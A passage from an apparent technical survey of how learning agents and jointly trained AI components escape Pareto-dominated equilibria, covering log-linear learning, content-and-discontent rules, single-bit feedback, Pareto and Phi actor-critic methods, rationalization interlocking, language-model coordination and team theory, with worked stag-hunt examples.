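When the subagents share a payoff, that payoff is the potential, so the rule favours the best outcome. In the climbing game, where fictitious play stopped at 7, players with τ = 1 spend 97.3 percent of rounds at 11. If they start at 7, they need about 3,300 rounds on average to reach 11. With τ = 0.5, the share rises to 99.96 percent, but the wait grows to about 2.8 million rounds.

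The wait comes from the low-paying cells between the two peaks. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games with continuous choices and adds a small term that gives the potential a single peak. The learners solve a series of simpler problems while a coordinator passes on aggregate information, and they approach the peak exponentially fast. No small adjustment would give the stag hunt a single peak, because its two strict equilibria are separate peaks.

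Log-linear learning also favors the worse equilibrium in that game. The potential is 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 at a mismatch, so with noise τ = 0.5 the subagents spend about 85 percent of rounds at (B, B) and 12 percent at (A, A). With less noise, they spend even more time at (B, B). The rule favors the best outcome only when that outcome maximizes both the potential and the total payoff.

A designer can arrange that by choosing the payoffs. For a wind farm, Marden and colleagues describe setting each turbine's payoff to its marginal contribution, which is the farm's total power when the turbine is running minus the total when it is not. Total power then becomes the potential. But calculating this contribution requires knowing how the turbines affect one another, which the engineers don't know.

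### Content and discontent subagents

For such cases, Marden and colleagues designed a rule in which each subagent sees only its own action and payoff. They scale all payoffs to be at least 0 and less than 1.

1. Each subagent has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, either content or discontent.
2. A content subagent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another one. The exponent c must be at least the number of subagents. A discontent subagent chooses at random.
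3. If a content subagent's action and payoff match its benchmarks, nothing changes. In every other case the new action and payoff u become the benchmarks, and the subagent is content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

The game must also be interdependent, meaning that however the subagents are divided into two groups, each group can always change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions. Marden and colleagues prove that the share of time the subagents spend at joint actions with the highest total payoff then approaches one as ε goes to zero.

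The stag hunt is interdependent. Dividing its payoffs by 5 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, when both subagents are content at (B, B), each tries A with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per round, so about 5,000 rounds pass before one of them does.

The subagent that tries A gets 0 and almost certainly becomes discontent. Its partner's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but because the new payoff differs from the benchmark, the partner stays content with a probability of only 16 percent. Usually both are soon discontent and choosing at random. If they then play (A, A), they become content together with a probability of about 16 percent, compared with 0.4 percent if they play (B, B).

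The search lasts about 18 rounds on average and ends at (A, A) about 91 percent of the time. The subagents leave (A, A) as often as they leave (B, B), but they usually return to (A, A). In the long run, they spend about 91 percent of rounds there and 5 percent at (B, B). With ε = 0.001, the share of rounds at (A, A) rises to 99 percent, and the wait before anyone leaves (B, B) grows to 500,000 rounds.

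The rule favours (A, A) because a subagent becomes content more easily when its payoff is higher. The subagents therefore find it harder to settle anywhere else, even though they never learn that (A, A) is an option for the pair.

The rule can even reach an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, such as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A subagent that stops cooperating raises its own payoff, but its partner then becomes discontent and starts to play at random. This changes the first subagent's payoff again, so the new arrangement doesn't last. A related rule, trial and error learning, is designed to reach only equilibria. According to *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025), when its noise is close to zero, it spends almost all its time in the equilibria with the highest total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, because it is the only equilibrium.

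The main weakness is long waiting times. Because c can't be smaller than the number of subagents, ten subagents with ε = 0.1 wait about a billion rounds for the first experiment. With a fixed ε, they also never settle permanently. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, set out to guarantee convergence.

### One bit per round

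A little communication can considerably shorten the search for the best equilibrium. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025), each subagent broadcasts a single bit per round.

1. For K rounds, every subagent plays at random.
2. After each of these rounds, a subagent with payoff u broadcasts 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and 0 otherwise. (It can also insist on a minimum payoff and broadcast 0 whenever it gets less.)
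3. If all the bits are 1, each subagent adds a point to the action it has just played.
4. After K rounds, each subagent plays its highest-scoring action for good.

With n subagents and total payoff W, the probability that all the bits are 1 is ε^(n−W), which is highest at the best joint action. In the scaled stag hunt with ε = 0.1, that probability is 40 percent at (A, A), 6 percent at (B, B) and 4 percent at a mismatch. After 100 rounds, a subagent can expect about 11 points for A and fewer than 3 for B, which would normally be enough to show that A is better.

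The proof requires more exploration than that, about 44,000 rounds in a run of a million by Kiremitci and colleagues' formula. The expected loss compared with always playing the best joint action grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, provided that ε is small enough (below about 0.177 here) and one joint action is strictly better than all the others. If joint actions tie for best, each subagent might play its part of a different one. In the insist-or-yield game, where it is equally good for either subagent to insist while the other yields, both could insist and earn nothing.

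The logarithm also doesn't account for the number of subagents. If every joint action meets the minimum payoffs, the exploration length in the formula grows at least with the fourth power of the number of joint actions. Ten subagents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, which puts the exploration length at more than 500 billion rounds. This is a worst-case requirement. Kiremitci and colleagues also simulated ten-agent games with shorter explorations. In one of those games, they ran Marden and colleagues' rule for 10 billion steps as well. Even with the best ε they tried, the agents spent a negligible share of the time at the optimum, and their total averaged about 11 percent below the best total.

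In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), subagents pass bits along a changing network, so not every subagent has to hear every bit directly. If the longest path in the underlying network has D links, a bit reaches every subagent within D phases, unless the same subagent drops out D times in a row.

Subagents that see the joint action can record the whole payoff table. *Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm, 2003) uses this in coordination games where the agents may prefer different equilibria, do not know the payoffs and see them only with noise. Its algorithms reach a nearly Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds.

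A rough calculation shows that this can be quick in a small game. If noise shifts every payoff in the stag hunt by up to 2.5 either way, about 93 observations of each joint action, or 372 rounds in all, would bring every estimate within 1 of the truth with 99 percent probability. The subagents could then distinguish the payoff of 4 at (A, A) from the payoff of 2 at (B, B). They would still have to agree beforehand on how to use the estimates to make a choice, especially if two equilibria look equally good. With many subagents, the table would be too big to fill in.

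### Assuming the best of the others

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards over many steps, and the payoff table is usually far too large to write down. Pareto Actor-Critic, an algorithm by Christianos and colleagues, changes what each agent assumes about its partners. Each agent has an "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates the reward from a joint action. To train its actor, an agent scores each of its actions as if its partners would respond in whatever way gives that agent the highest reward. In the stag hunt, A scores 4 and B scores 3, even if the partner has played B in every round so far.

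This optimism makes sense in no-conflict games, because the outcome that is best for one agent is best for all. It requires a critic that takes every agent's actions as input during training, but afterwards each agent can act on its own observations.

Christianos and colleagues trained Pareto Actor-Critic with five random seeds on all 21 structurally different no-conflict games with two players and two actions. It reached the best equilibrium every time. Fifteen of these games have only one equilibrium, so only the other six test whether an algorithm can reach the best of several. Two standard algorithms did not consistently solve three of those six, and all three resemble the stag hunt. Pareto Actor-Critic also reached the payoff of 11 in the climbing game.

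In one of the larger tasks, two agents earn 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. Of the nine algorithms tested, only Pareto Actor-Critic and an approximate version of it scored well above zero. In another, two agents push a boulder and receive a penalty for pushing alone. Pareto Actor-Critic ended with higher returns than the others, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because each agent kept trying the joint push while its partner was still learning.

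Being optimistic about the other agents doesn't help an agent choose between two equally good outcomes. Friends Q-learning, an older algorithm, makes the same optimistic assumption, and its agents sometimes aimed at different best equilibria in a game where the penalty for doing so is 100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this because its actors learn a policy and gradually commit to one of the two. Its drawback is the number of joint actions the critic has to compare. The approximate version considers agents in pairs, which takes much less computation, but it converged to a worse equilibrium in a three-agent climbing game where the reward depends on all three agents at once.

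When agents want different outcomes, an agent can no longer assume that the others will do whatever suits it best. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to maximise their total expected reward while keeping each agent's estimated swap regret below a limit. A critic predicts how much an agent would have gained from each alternative action. If an agent's regret exceeds the limit, the penalty on regret rises until the regret falls back below it. In a stag hunt, both (A, A) and (B, B) satisfy the limit, so training favours the one with the higher total reward.

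Lee and colleagues used a stag hunt where a hare always pays 3, which raises the threshold for hunting stag from 2/3 to 3/4. Their agents consistently reached the better equilibrium, while the standard algorithms tended towards the safe one. They also tested their agents on a task where agents must cover several landmarks without colliding.

| Algorithm | Average reward | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
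| Phi-Actor-Critic | −42.2 | 460 |
| MADDPG | −53.6 | 2,178 |
| MAPPO | −55.7 | 988 |
| QMIX | −88.5 | 390 |
| COMA | −91.2 | 44 |

COMA had by far the lowest regret and also the worst reward, much like two subagents at (B, B).

The other results are less clear-cut. In a task called Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many, Phi-Actor-Critic collected 134 on average, compared with 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX, but MAPPO divided its harvest more equally. On an index that combines the two measures, Phi-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, a small difference given that MAPPO's scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 over five runs. In a chasing game, regret was spread much more evenly under Phi-Actor-Critic than under MAPPO, but its reward was only 12.6, compared with 227.7 for MAPPO, so which did better depends on whether one cares more about evenly spread regret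 or reward.

Lee and colleagues also report mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 5. In a single round, defecting would gain 2, far more than the regret limit of 0.15. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if the agents' later behaviour penalises defection, and the plotted paths don't show whether it does.

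### Payments from an outsider

If the subagents already use no-regret rules and nobody can replace those rules, an outsider can still pay the subagents to move to an equilibrium it chooses. This outsider, called a mediator, has no stake in the game, unlike the learners that paid each other. Brian Hu Zhang, Gabriele Farina and colleagues studied the problem in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023).

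In the stag hunt, the mediator could promise 2.5 to any subagent that plays A while its partner plays B. A then earns 4 if the partner plays A and 2.5 if the partner plays B, while B earns 3 or 2, so A is better in both cases. Two exponential-weights learners that start with a 1 percent chance of playing A, using the same step size as before, reach a 99 percent chance in about 76 rounds. The mediator gives out about 40 points in total. Once both subagents play A, it gives out nothing, but it has to keep the promise in place in case one of them switches back to B.

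Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for a mediator to steer all no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. A no-regret learner can keep making mistakes as long as they become a smaller share of all rounds, and those mistakes could cost the mediator money. The total budget therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, but it can grow slowly enough for the average payment per round to shrink to zero. Steering is then cheap per round in the long run, if the mediator can observe play, has money to spend and already knows which equilibrium it wants.

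### Partners who follow a different rule

Regret guarantees hold whatever the partner does, but most guarantees of reaching the best outcome require every agent to follow the learning rule. For example, a Pareto Actor-Critic agent that always assumes its partner will hunt stag would keep hunting stag with a partner that only hunts hare, and earn 0 instead of the 2 it would get by hunting hare.

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines how one deviant can affect subagents that follow the content-and-discontent rule. If the deviant plays at random, the others' payoffs keep changing, so they stay discontent and play at random too. A subagent in the stag hunt would then average 2.25, although it could get 2.5 by always playing B.

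A deviant that always plays the same action can do subtler damage. In one of their three-player games, player 3 is stuck on one action, which makes player 1's payoff independent of what player 2 does. Player 2 can get up to 0.9 if player 1 accepts 0, but at most 0.1 if player 1 takes 0.1. Player 1 takes the 0.1 because it can't tell from its own payoffs how much player 2 loses, so the two end up with 0.2 between them instead of 0.9.

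Shah and Marden prove that if subagents see only their own actions and payoffs, every learning rule fails in some interdependent game when just one subagent ignores the rule and either acts randomly or never changes its action. The others would need a way to notice that it isn't following the rule, which probably requires communication.

A selfish subagent can exploit the rule by making itself harder to satisfy. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma that pays each subagent 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0. They add a parameter b to the rule, so that a subagent becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)). If one subagent uses b = 1 and the other uses b = 1/2, the first is harder to satisfy, and the pair ends up maximising a total in which the first subagent's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5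 = 1.5, but the first subagent defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the pair ends up at that outcome.

The proof of their general theorem uses a similar trick. A subagent can follow the rule but feed it payoffs that exaggerate how much it prefers its favourite outcome. For any rule of this kind that always maximises the true total payoff, there is some game in which a subagent gains by cheating.

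This is a serious problem in a market of competing firms but not in the stag hunt, where both subagents like (A, A) best. Exaggerating therefore changes nothing there, and a subagent that seeks only its own highest payoff aims for the same outcome as the other. Faulty partners remain a danger in both settings.

### Which total to maximise

Most of these rules maximise the sum of the subagents' payoffs, and any outcome that does so is Pareto-optimal. In a no-conflict game the choice of welfare measure hardly matters, because every sensible measure ranks the outcome that all the subagents prefer first. When interests differ, someone has to decide how much weight to give each subagent's payoffs. Doubling one subagent's payoffs can change which joint action has the highest sum, even though it leaves that subagent's preferences and best replies unchanged.

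The sum of payoffs is also only one way to measure which outcome is best. Suppose one outcome gives two subagents 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* tests its method with both measures, and Kiremitci and colleagues let the designer give each subagent a weight. The designer still has to decide which measure is fair. For a wind farm, the sum is an easy choice because it equals the power that the farm sells.

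### How this fits with the hardness results

Finding a good equilibrium is NP-hard in many succinctly described games. This doesn't contradict the theorems about these rules, because none of the rules is guaranteed to be fast in every large game. Log-linear learning can stay at a lower peak for an enormous number of rounds. The content-and-discontent rule experiments less often with each added subagent, and the single-bit method has to sample a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of subagents. Pareto Actor-Critic compares those joint actions inside its critic, while its pairwise approximation and Phi-Actor-Critic are not guaranteed to find the best outcome. A mediator avoids the search only if someone else has already found the target.

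These limits hardly matter for two or three subagents with a few actions each. Two subagents stuck at (B, B) can reach (A, A) within a few hundred rounds using the single-bit method, or within several thousand if they see only their own payoffs.

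## AI components trained together

To show that a trained system is stuck in the same way as the two subagents at (B, B), a researcher has to identify the players, check that none could gain by changing alone, and find a joint behaviour that all of them would prefer. These steps are easy in a small game with a known payoff table, but most studies of systems built from neural networks complete only some of them.

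### Judging an action by its average result

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) tested reinforcement learners on the climbing game. Each of the two learners estimated the reward for each of its actions and increasingly chose the actions with higher estimates. Like fictitious players, they typically moved from the cell with a reward of 5 to the cell with a reward of 6 and then settled at 7, although the game has an equilibrium with a reward of 11.

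Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that saw their partner's actions and estimated the payoff of every joint action. This helped little because the learners still ranked their own actions by average payoff against the partner's past behaviour.

The cause is known as relative overgeneralisation, a term from R. Paul Wiegand's work on evolutionary algorithms in the early 2000s. A learner judges each action by its average result with partners who are still exploring. An action that does fairly well against everything therefore scores higher than one that does very well against a single reply. In the climbing game, Row must play action 1 to reach the best outcome, but against a partner who chooses at random, action 1 has the lowest average payoff of Row's three actions. By the time the partner explores less, both learners have usually settled on other actions.

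In 2006 Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed lenient learning, in which a learner ignores most of its poor results early in training. Suppose Row tries each action five times against a partner who chooses at random, and keeps only the best result for each. Row's best result for action 1 will be 11 about 87 percent of the time, and no other action can give more than 7. But when payoffs are themselves random, a lenient learner can mistake a lucky draw for a good action.

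### A selector and a classifier

Some text classifiers have two parts. A generator selects a few words or sentences, and a predictor classifies the text from that selection alone. The selection serves as an explanation, because the predictor can't have used anything else. The training data doesn't mark which words the generator should select, and both parts learn only by reducing the same classification error.

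In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu and colleagues identified a problem with this design that they call model interlocking. If the generator starts by selecting a poor sentence, the predictor learns to classify from that sentence and does badly on a better one it has never seen. Switching to the better sentence would then raise the error, so the generator keeps selecting the poor one.

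They illustrate this with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. The payoff in each cell goes to both parts and equals the negative of the error.

| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator selects sentence 1** | −1 | −10 |
| **Generator selects sentence 2** | −20 | −2 |

Both matching pairs of actions are strict equilibria, and both parts prefer the first. The first is also risk-dominant, as the better equilibrium must be in a two-action game with shared payoffs. The product of the two parts' losses from deviating alone is 19 × 9 = 171 at the better equilibrium and 8 × 18 = 144 at the worse one. The parts can therefore get stuck in the worse equilibrium only because of where they start.

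To test whether this happens in practice, Yu and colleagues trained such a system to rate one aspect of a beer, such as its aroma, from a written review. The first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance and is almost never the right one to select for aroma or palate. The researchers trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then trained both parts together. The table compares the original design with their remedy, A2R. "Agreement" measures how well the selected words match those that human annotators marked, from 0 to 100.

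| Aspect and passes on first sentences | Original: accuracy | Original: agreement | A2R: accuracy | A2R: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, none | 84.2 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 70.0 |
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, none | 83.8 | 51.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

After 20 passes, the original generator selected the first sentence in 80.5 percent of the aroma reviews and in every palate review. The same design reached 84.2 and 83.8 percent accuracy from an ordinary start, so a better joint behaviour existed.

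The researchers created this trap deliberately, though, and the evidence from ordinary training is weaker. During the first six passes of ordinary training for palate, the generator selected sentences about aroma in more than 20 percent of the reviews. This suggests that the generator is drawn towards poor selections, but not that it gets stuck in them. Yu and colleagues saw no severe interlocking for appearance.

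A2R adds a second predictor, which reads the whole text with each sentence weighted by the generator's probability of selecting it. The generator learns from this second predictor's error and from the gap between the two predictors, so it gets some information about sentences it rarely selects. A2R rescued most of the skewed runs but not the palate run with 20 passes. A version whose generator learned only from the second predictor also failed on that run, with an agreement of 2.2, even though interlocking should be impossible there. Yu and colleagues suspect that the long pre-training had left the predictor barely able to learn. If so, their most extreme case may have little to do with equilibria.

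### Later remedies and what they recover

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (Li, Antognini and Faltings, 2022) argues that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and needs careful tuning. Its alternative first trains the generator and predictor together, then trains a new generator with the predictor fixed, and finally adjusts the predictor with the new generator fixed. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) responds that the generator and predictor can still interlock in the first stage, leaving the second stage with a poor predictor.

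Ruggeri and Signorelli's method, GenSPP, keeps a population of generators and trains a predictor from scratch for each one. It scores each pair, then combines and randomly alters the better generators to produce the next generation. Because each predictor starts untrained, a generator can't raise its score by adapting to what a predictor learned earlier.

One experiment compared GenSPP with four other remedies on social media posts labelled for hate speech. In the skewed runs, the generator was first trained to select or skip a post's first word depending on the post's label, so that the choice itself could reveal the label.

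| Method | Classification, ordinary start | Classification, skewed start | Agreement, ordinary start | Agreement, skewed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR (both parts share an encoder) | 72.1 | 71.0 | 31.2 | 7.2 |
| MGR (several generators) | 71.1 | 71.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| MCD (a second predictor reads the full text) | 70.4 | 70.9 | 27.9 | 13.9 |
| G-RAT (an attention-based guide) | 73.9 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
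| GenSPP | 69.7 | 69.9 | 42.6 | 42.8 |

GenSPP had an easier test than the other methods, because only one generator in its starting population was skewed and the rest were random. It was also slower, taking about 78 minutes per run on posts of at most 30 tokens, compared with about 4 minutes for the others.

With a skewed start, FR's agreement with the annotators falls from 31.2 to 7.2, but its classification score falls by only about one point. The two parts are trained mainly to classify, so by their own payoff the poor selection is hardly worse than the good one, though it is worse for a reader who wants to know which words mattered. In the beer experiments, by contrast, 20 skewed passes lowered the original design's accuracy by 7 to 8 points, so both parts did end up with a lower payoff. Those runs are much better evidence of a Pareto-dominated equilibrium.

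### Local optimum or bad equilibrium?

The generator and the predictor reduce the same error, so one might call their trap an ordinary local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. Yu and colleagues' main theorem supports this description. It shows that the error is a concave function of the generator's choices, assuming the predictor always adapts perfectly.

In the two-sentence example, let q be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. The average error is 20 − 19q for a predictor that fits sentence 1 and 2 + 8q for one that fits sentence 2. The better of the two predictors has an error of 2 at q = 0, about 7.3 at q = 2/3 and 1 at q = 1. A generator that moves gradually from q = 0 to q = 1 therefore has to pass through higher error, even if the predictor adapts instantly. GenSPP can avoid this because it can jump directly from q = 0 to q = 1 and evaluate the result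 after retraining the predictor.

In *Deep Learning Games*, Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) turned the training of a neural network into a game in which some players choose the network's weights and others choose straight-line approximations to its curved functions. For networks without loops, built from smooth convex functions, they proved that the game's Nash equilibria correspond one to one with the critical points of the training problem, where the slope of the error gives no direction of improvement. These points include bad local optima. For such a network, being stuck at a bad equilibrium therefore means being stuck at a bad critical point.

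Both descriptions also fit any strict equilibrium of a game with shared payoffs, if the players adjust their probabilities in small steps. A small shift by any one player lowers the average payoff, and the effects of several very small shifts add up. A small joint change therefore lowers the payoff too, which makes the equilibrium a local optimum.

An equilibrium that isn't strict may not be a local optimum of the shared payoff. Suppose two parts each control one number, and both receive the product of the two numbers as their payoff. If both numbers are zero, neither part can change the payoff alone, so this is an equilibrium. But raising both numbers slightly makes the product positive, so it isn't a local optimum. A little noise in training is usually enough to move the parts away from such a point.

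The game description matters most when the parts have different payoffs. In the stag hunt, a subagent that counts only its own payoff should play A only if its partner does so with a probability above 2/3. Now suppose a designer trains both subagents on the sum of their payoffs. If the partner plays A with probability q, A's advantage over B becomes

[8q + 3(1 − q)] − [3q + 4(1 − q)] = 6q − 1,

so the threshold drops to 1/6. Two gradual learners that start at 0.5 now reach (A, A) instead of (B, B). (B, B) is still an equilibrium and a local optimum of the sum, but far fewer starting points lead there. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where a lone defector earns 5, the same calculation gives 2q + 1. That is always positive, so subagents trained on the sum leave mutual defection from any starting point.

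An engineer who treated the problem only as a local optimum might try larger steps or a new starting point. Analyzing it as a game suggests that changing what each component is rewarded for could also help. That remedy isn't available for the generator and predictor, which already share their payoff.

### Agents that leave the work to a partner

Agents that share a reward can also settle into poor joint behaviour. In *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to earn a team reward in simple grid worlds and found that one agent could become "lazy". Once one agent had learned a useful routine, its partner's exploration got in the way and lowered the team's reward, so the partner learned to do very little. To address this, they estimated the team's future reward as the sum of each agent's contribution. Pairs trained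 this way earned more, so a better joint behaviour existed.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents in a pair of language models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. One model plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the steps. During training, one model came to dominate while the other contributed little, so the pair worked much like a single model. The paper attributes this partly to a training formula that divides by the number of turns in a conversation and so favours short exchanges. It proposes removing that bias and rewarding turns that influence what follows.

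The improved results show that the two models could work together better, but not that the lazy behaviour was a bad equilibrium of the original task, because the remedy also changed what the models were trained to maximise. If the original formula favoured short exchanges, the models may have been doing what it rewarded.

### Choosing one convention for language models

Groups of language models can often coordinate in several ways, such as dividing a problem between them or each solving it and then debating the answers. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that such groups are unstable because nothing determines which convention they will follow. The players are language-model agents that share a public record of the conversation. Their actions are settings in one version of the method, such as how randomly a model picks its words and whether it may use tools, and the words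 themselves in the other. The payoffs come from the task, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

DICE gives each agent a bonus for randomising, weighted by α. In equilibrium, the probability that an agent picks an action with expected payoff u is proportional to e^(u/α), as in log-linear learning. Xie and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium remains if the bonus is strong enough compared with the agents' influence on one another. Under some further conditions, gradual updates converge to it quickly.

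They demonstrate this in a game where two players each get 1 if both play L, 0.7 if both play R, and 0 if they differ. The game has three equilibria when α is below about 0.261, but above that value it has only one, in which both players favour L. At α = 0.27, each plays L about 97 percent of the time.

However, a unique equilibrium may be a bad one. Applying the same rule to the stag hunt, where A's advantage is 3p − 2, also leaves a single equilibrium once α exceeds about 0.32. Just above that value, each subagent plays B more than 99 percent of the time in equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise in Xie and colleagues' example because the players share a payoff, which makes the better equilibrium risk-dominant too. Their regret bound doesn't rule the problem out either, since it measures loss relative to the equilibrium the bonus selects.

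Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-4B stayed fixed while a small added network learned to choose high-level actions and settings. Without the bonus, the agents kept switching between ways of playing, so they were unstable rather than locked in. Agents that debated before each move settled about 0.14 below the reference payoff and stayed there. The researchers interpret this as defensive randomising, in which each agent hedges against the other's criticism. With the bonus, the shortfall shrank towards zero, and after 80 rounds of training it was more than 20 times smaller than without the bonus.

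The version that adjusts only settings beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. Part of that gain comes from selecting the best of eight attempts. A separate comparison measures how much the learned coordination adds.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 76.4 |
| One model, best of several attempts with a matched token budget | 77.9 |
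| Three agents with fixed settings, one attempt | 78.5 |
| Three agents with DICE, one attempt | 79.8 |
| Three agents with DICE, best of eight attempts | 81.2 |

With one attempt each, DICE scores 1.3 points higher than three agents with fixed settings. The gain is modest, and it isn't clear that better equilibrium selection causes it. Xie and colleagues directly checked their condition for a unique equilibrium only in Hanabi, because checking it on the larger tasks would take too much computation.

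Their results for the cooking game Overcooked-AI also show little sign of agents locked into private conventions. Such agents should do worse with unfamiliar partners, but the debating agents scored 101.3 with their usual partners and 108.5 with new ones, and the DICE agents scored 110.4 and 110.6 respectively.

### A preference that later training removed

Perhaps agents could learn to prefer the better equilibrium before they face other games. Sampat (2026) tested this with two neural networks in a University of Warwick student dissertation, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*. Each network reads the payoffs of a two-player, two-action game and outputs a probability for each action. Training reduces the square of each network's regret against the other's current strategy. In 2025, Condorelli and Furlan found that networks trained this way on random games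 chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in about 80 percent of coordination games.

Sampat first trained the networks on about two million stag hunts. The early games were easy, with payoffs of 6 to 10 for hunting stag together, 1 to 3 for hunting hare together, and −5 to 0 for a mismatch. In nearly all of these games, the better equilibrium was also risk-dominant. Sampat gradually raised the payoff for hare in later games. The networks then trained on about three million random games of all kinds.

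At each stage, Sampat tested the networks on stag hunts where the two standards conflict. Sampat counted a result as a choice of stag only if both networks gave stag a probability above 95 percent.

| Stage of training | Both networks choose stag |
|---|---|
| After the simple stag hunts | 93.4 percent |
| After the varied stag hunts | 99.5 percent |
| Early in training on random games | 0 percent |

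The share stayed negligible for the rest of the logged run. The training objective did not penalise losing the preference, because regret is zero at either equilibrium. Training on other games could therefore change how the networks played stag hunts, as long as they still reached an equilibrium.

It is less clear what replaced the preference. The networks moved to the risk-dominant equilibrium in some games and randomised in others. At the end of training, the larger of the two networks' regrets averaged 0.14 of a game's payoff range, far above the 0.01 that Sampat allows for a Nash equilibrium. The networks also randomised in one of the benchmark prisoner's dilemmas, where one action is always better. They had evidently not finished learning, so the run is poor evidence that they had settled into a worse equilibrium. In three of a separate set of 16 standard games, they still chose the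 payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one.

In a second set of experiments, a mediator privately recommended an action to each network. Networks trained on ordinary regret learned to ignore the recommendations. Neither making the recommendation more prominent in the input nor forcing the network to combine it with the payoffs raised the success rate above zero. The rate rose to 43 percent when training started with games in which following the recommendations gave both networks a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium, but most networks stopped following them once they trained on a wider range of games. Sampat then replaced ordinary regret with a measure of how much a network could gain by disobeying each recommendation. With this objective, the networks learned to follow the mediator and kept doing so in coordination games they had not seen before.

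## Correcting a system one component at a time

A collection that training has left in a bad equilibrium might still put itself right in use, because its components can go on looking for mistakes. The hopeful argument runs like this:

1. Each component can detect and reduce its own error.
2. When no component can improve the system by changing alone, nothing is left to correct.
3. So a system whose components keep correcting themselves ends up corrected.

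The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that reducing a component's own errors improves the system. The stag hunt is a counterexample to the second premise as a general rule, since neither subagent can gain by switching alone at (B, B). But engineers usually build components to serve a shared goal, and the premise is true for some such goals.

### When separate improvement is enough

Team theory studies decision-makers who share a payoff but have different information. A team's decision rules are person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing its own rule alone. This is the Nash equilibrium condition for an identical-interest game. The rules are team-optimal if no joint change can raise the expected payoff.

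In 1962 Roy Radner found conditions under which person-by-person optimal rules are also team-optimal. The version of his theorem in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) covers teams in which members choose real numbers and their actions don't affect one another's information. Apart from some technical conditions, it requires the shared payoff to be concave and smooth in all the choices together. Concave means the payoff halfway between any two joint choices is at least the average of their payoffs, and smooth means the payoff has no kinks.

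If we ignore uncertainty and limits on the choices, the payoff has zero slope in each member's own direction wherever no member can gain by changing only its own choice. If the payoff is smooth, its slope in any joint direction is a combination of those separate slopes, so it is also zero. If the payoff is also concave, it is at its maximum there.

Suppose two pumps should deliver 10 litres a minute between them, and running either one hard causes wear. If they deliver x and y, the loss is

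(x + y − 10)² + x² + y².

Both pumps start at zero and take turns setting their flow to the best value given the other's. The first sets 5, the second 2.5, the first 3.75 and the second 3.125. The flows converge to 10/3 each, which is also the best joint choice, so correcting one component at a time works in this case.

A kink is enough to break this. Let two components choose settings x and y between 0 and 1, with a shared payoff of

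3 × min(x, y) − x − y.

This payoff is concave, but it has a kink wherever the settings are equal. Starting from (0, 0), the payoff falls from 0 to −1 if only one component raises its setting to 1, but rises to 1 if both do. Every pair of equal settings is a strict equilibrium, much like the equal effort levels in the Texas A&M experiment.

Correcting one component at a time can also get stuck when the payoff is smooth but not concave. In a two-action coordination game with shared payoffs, the average payoff changes smoothly with the players' probabilities, but every strict equilibrium is a local optimum, even the worse one.

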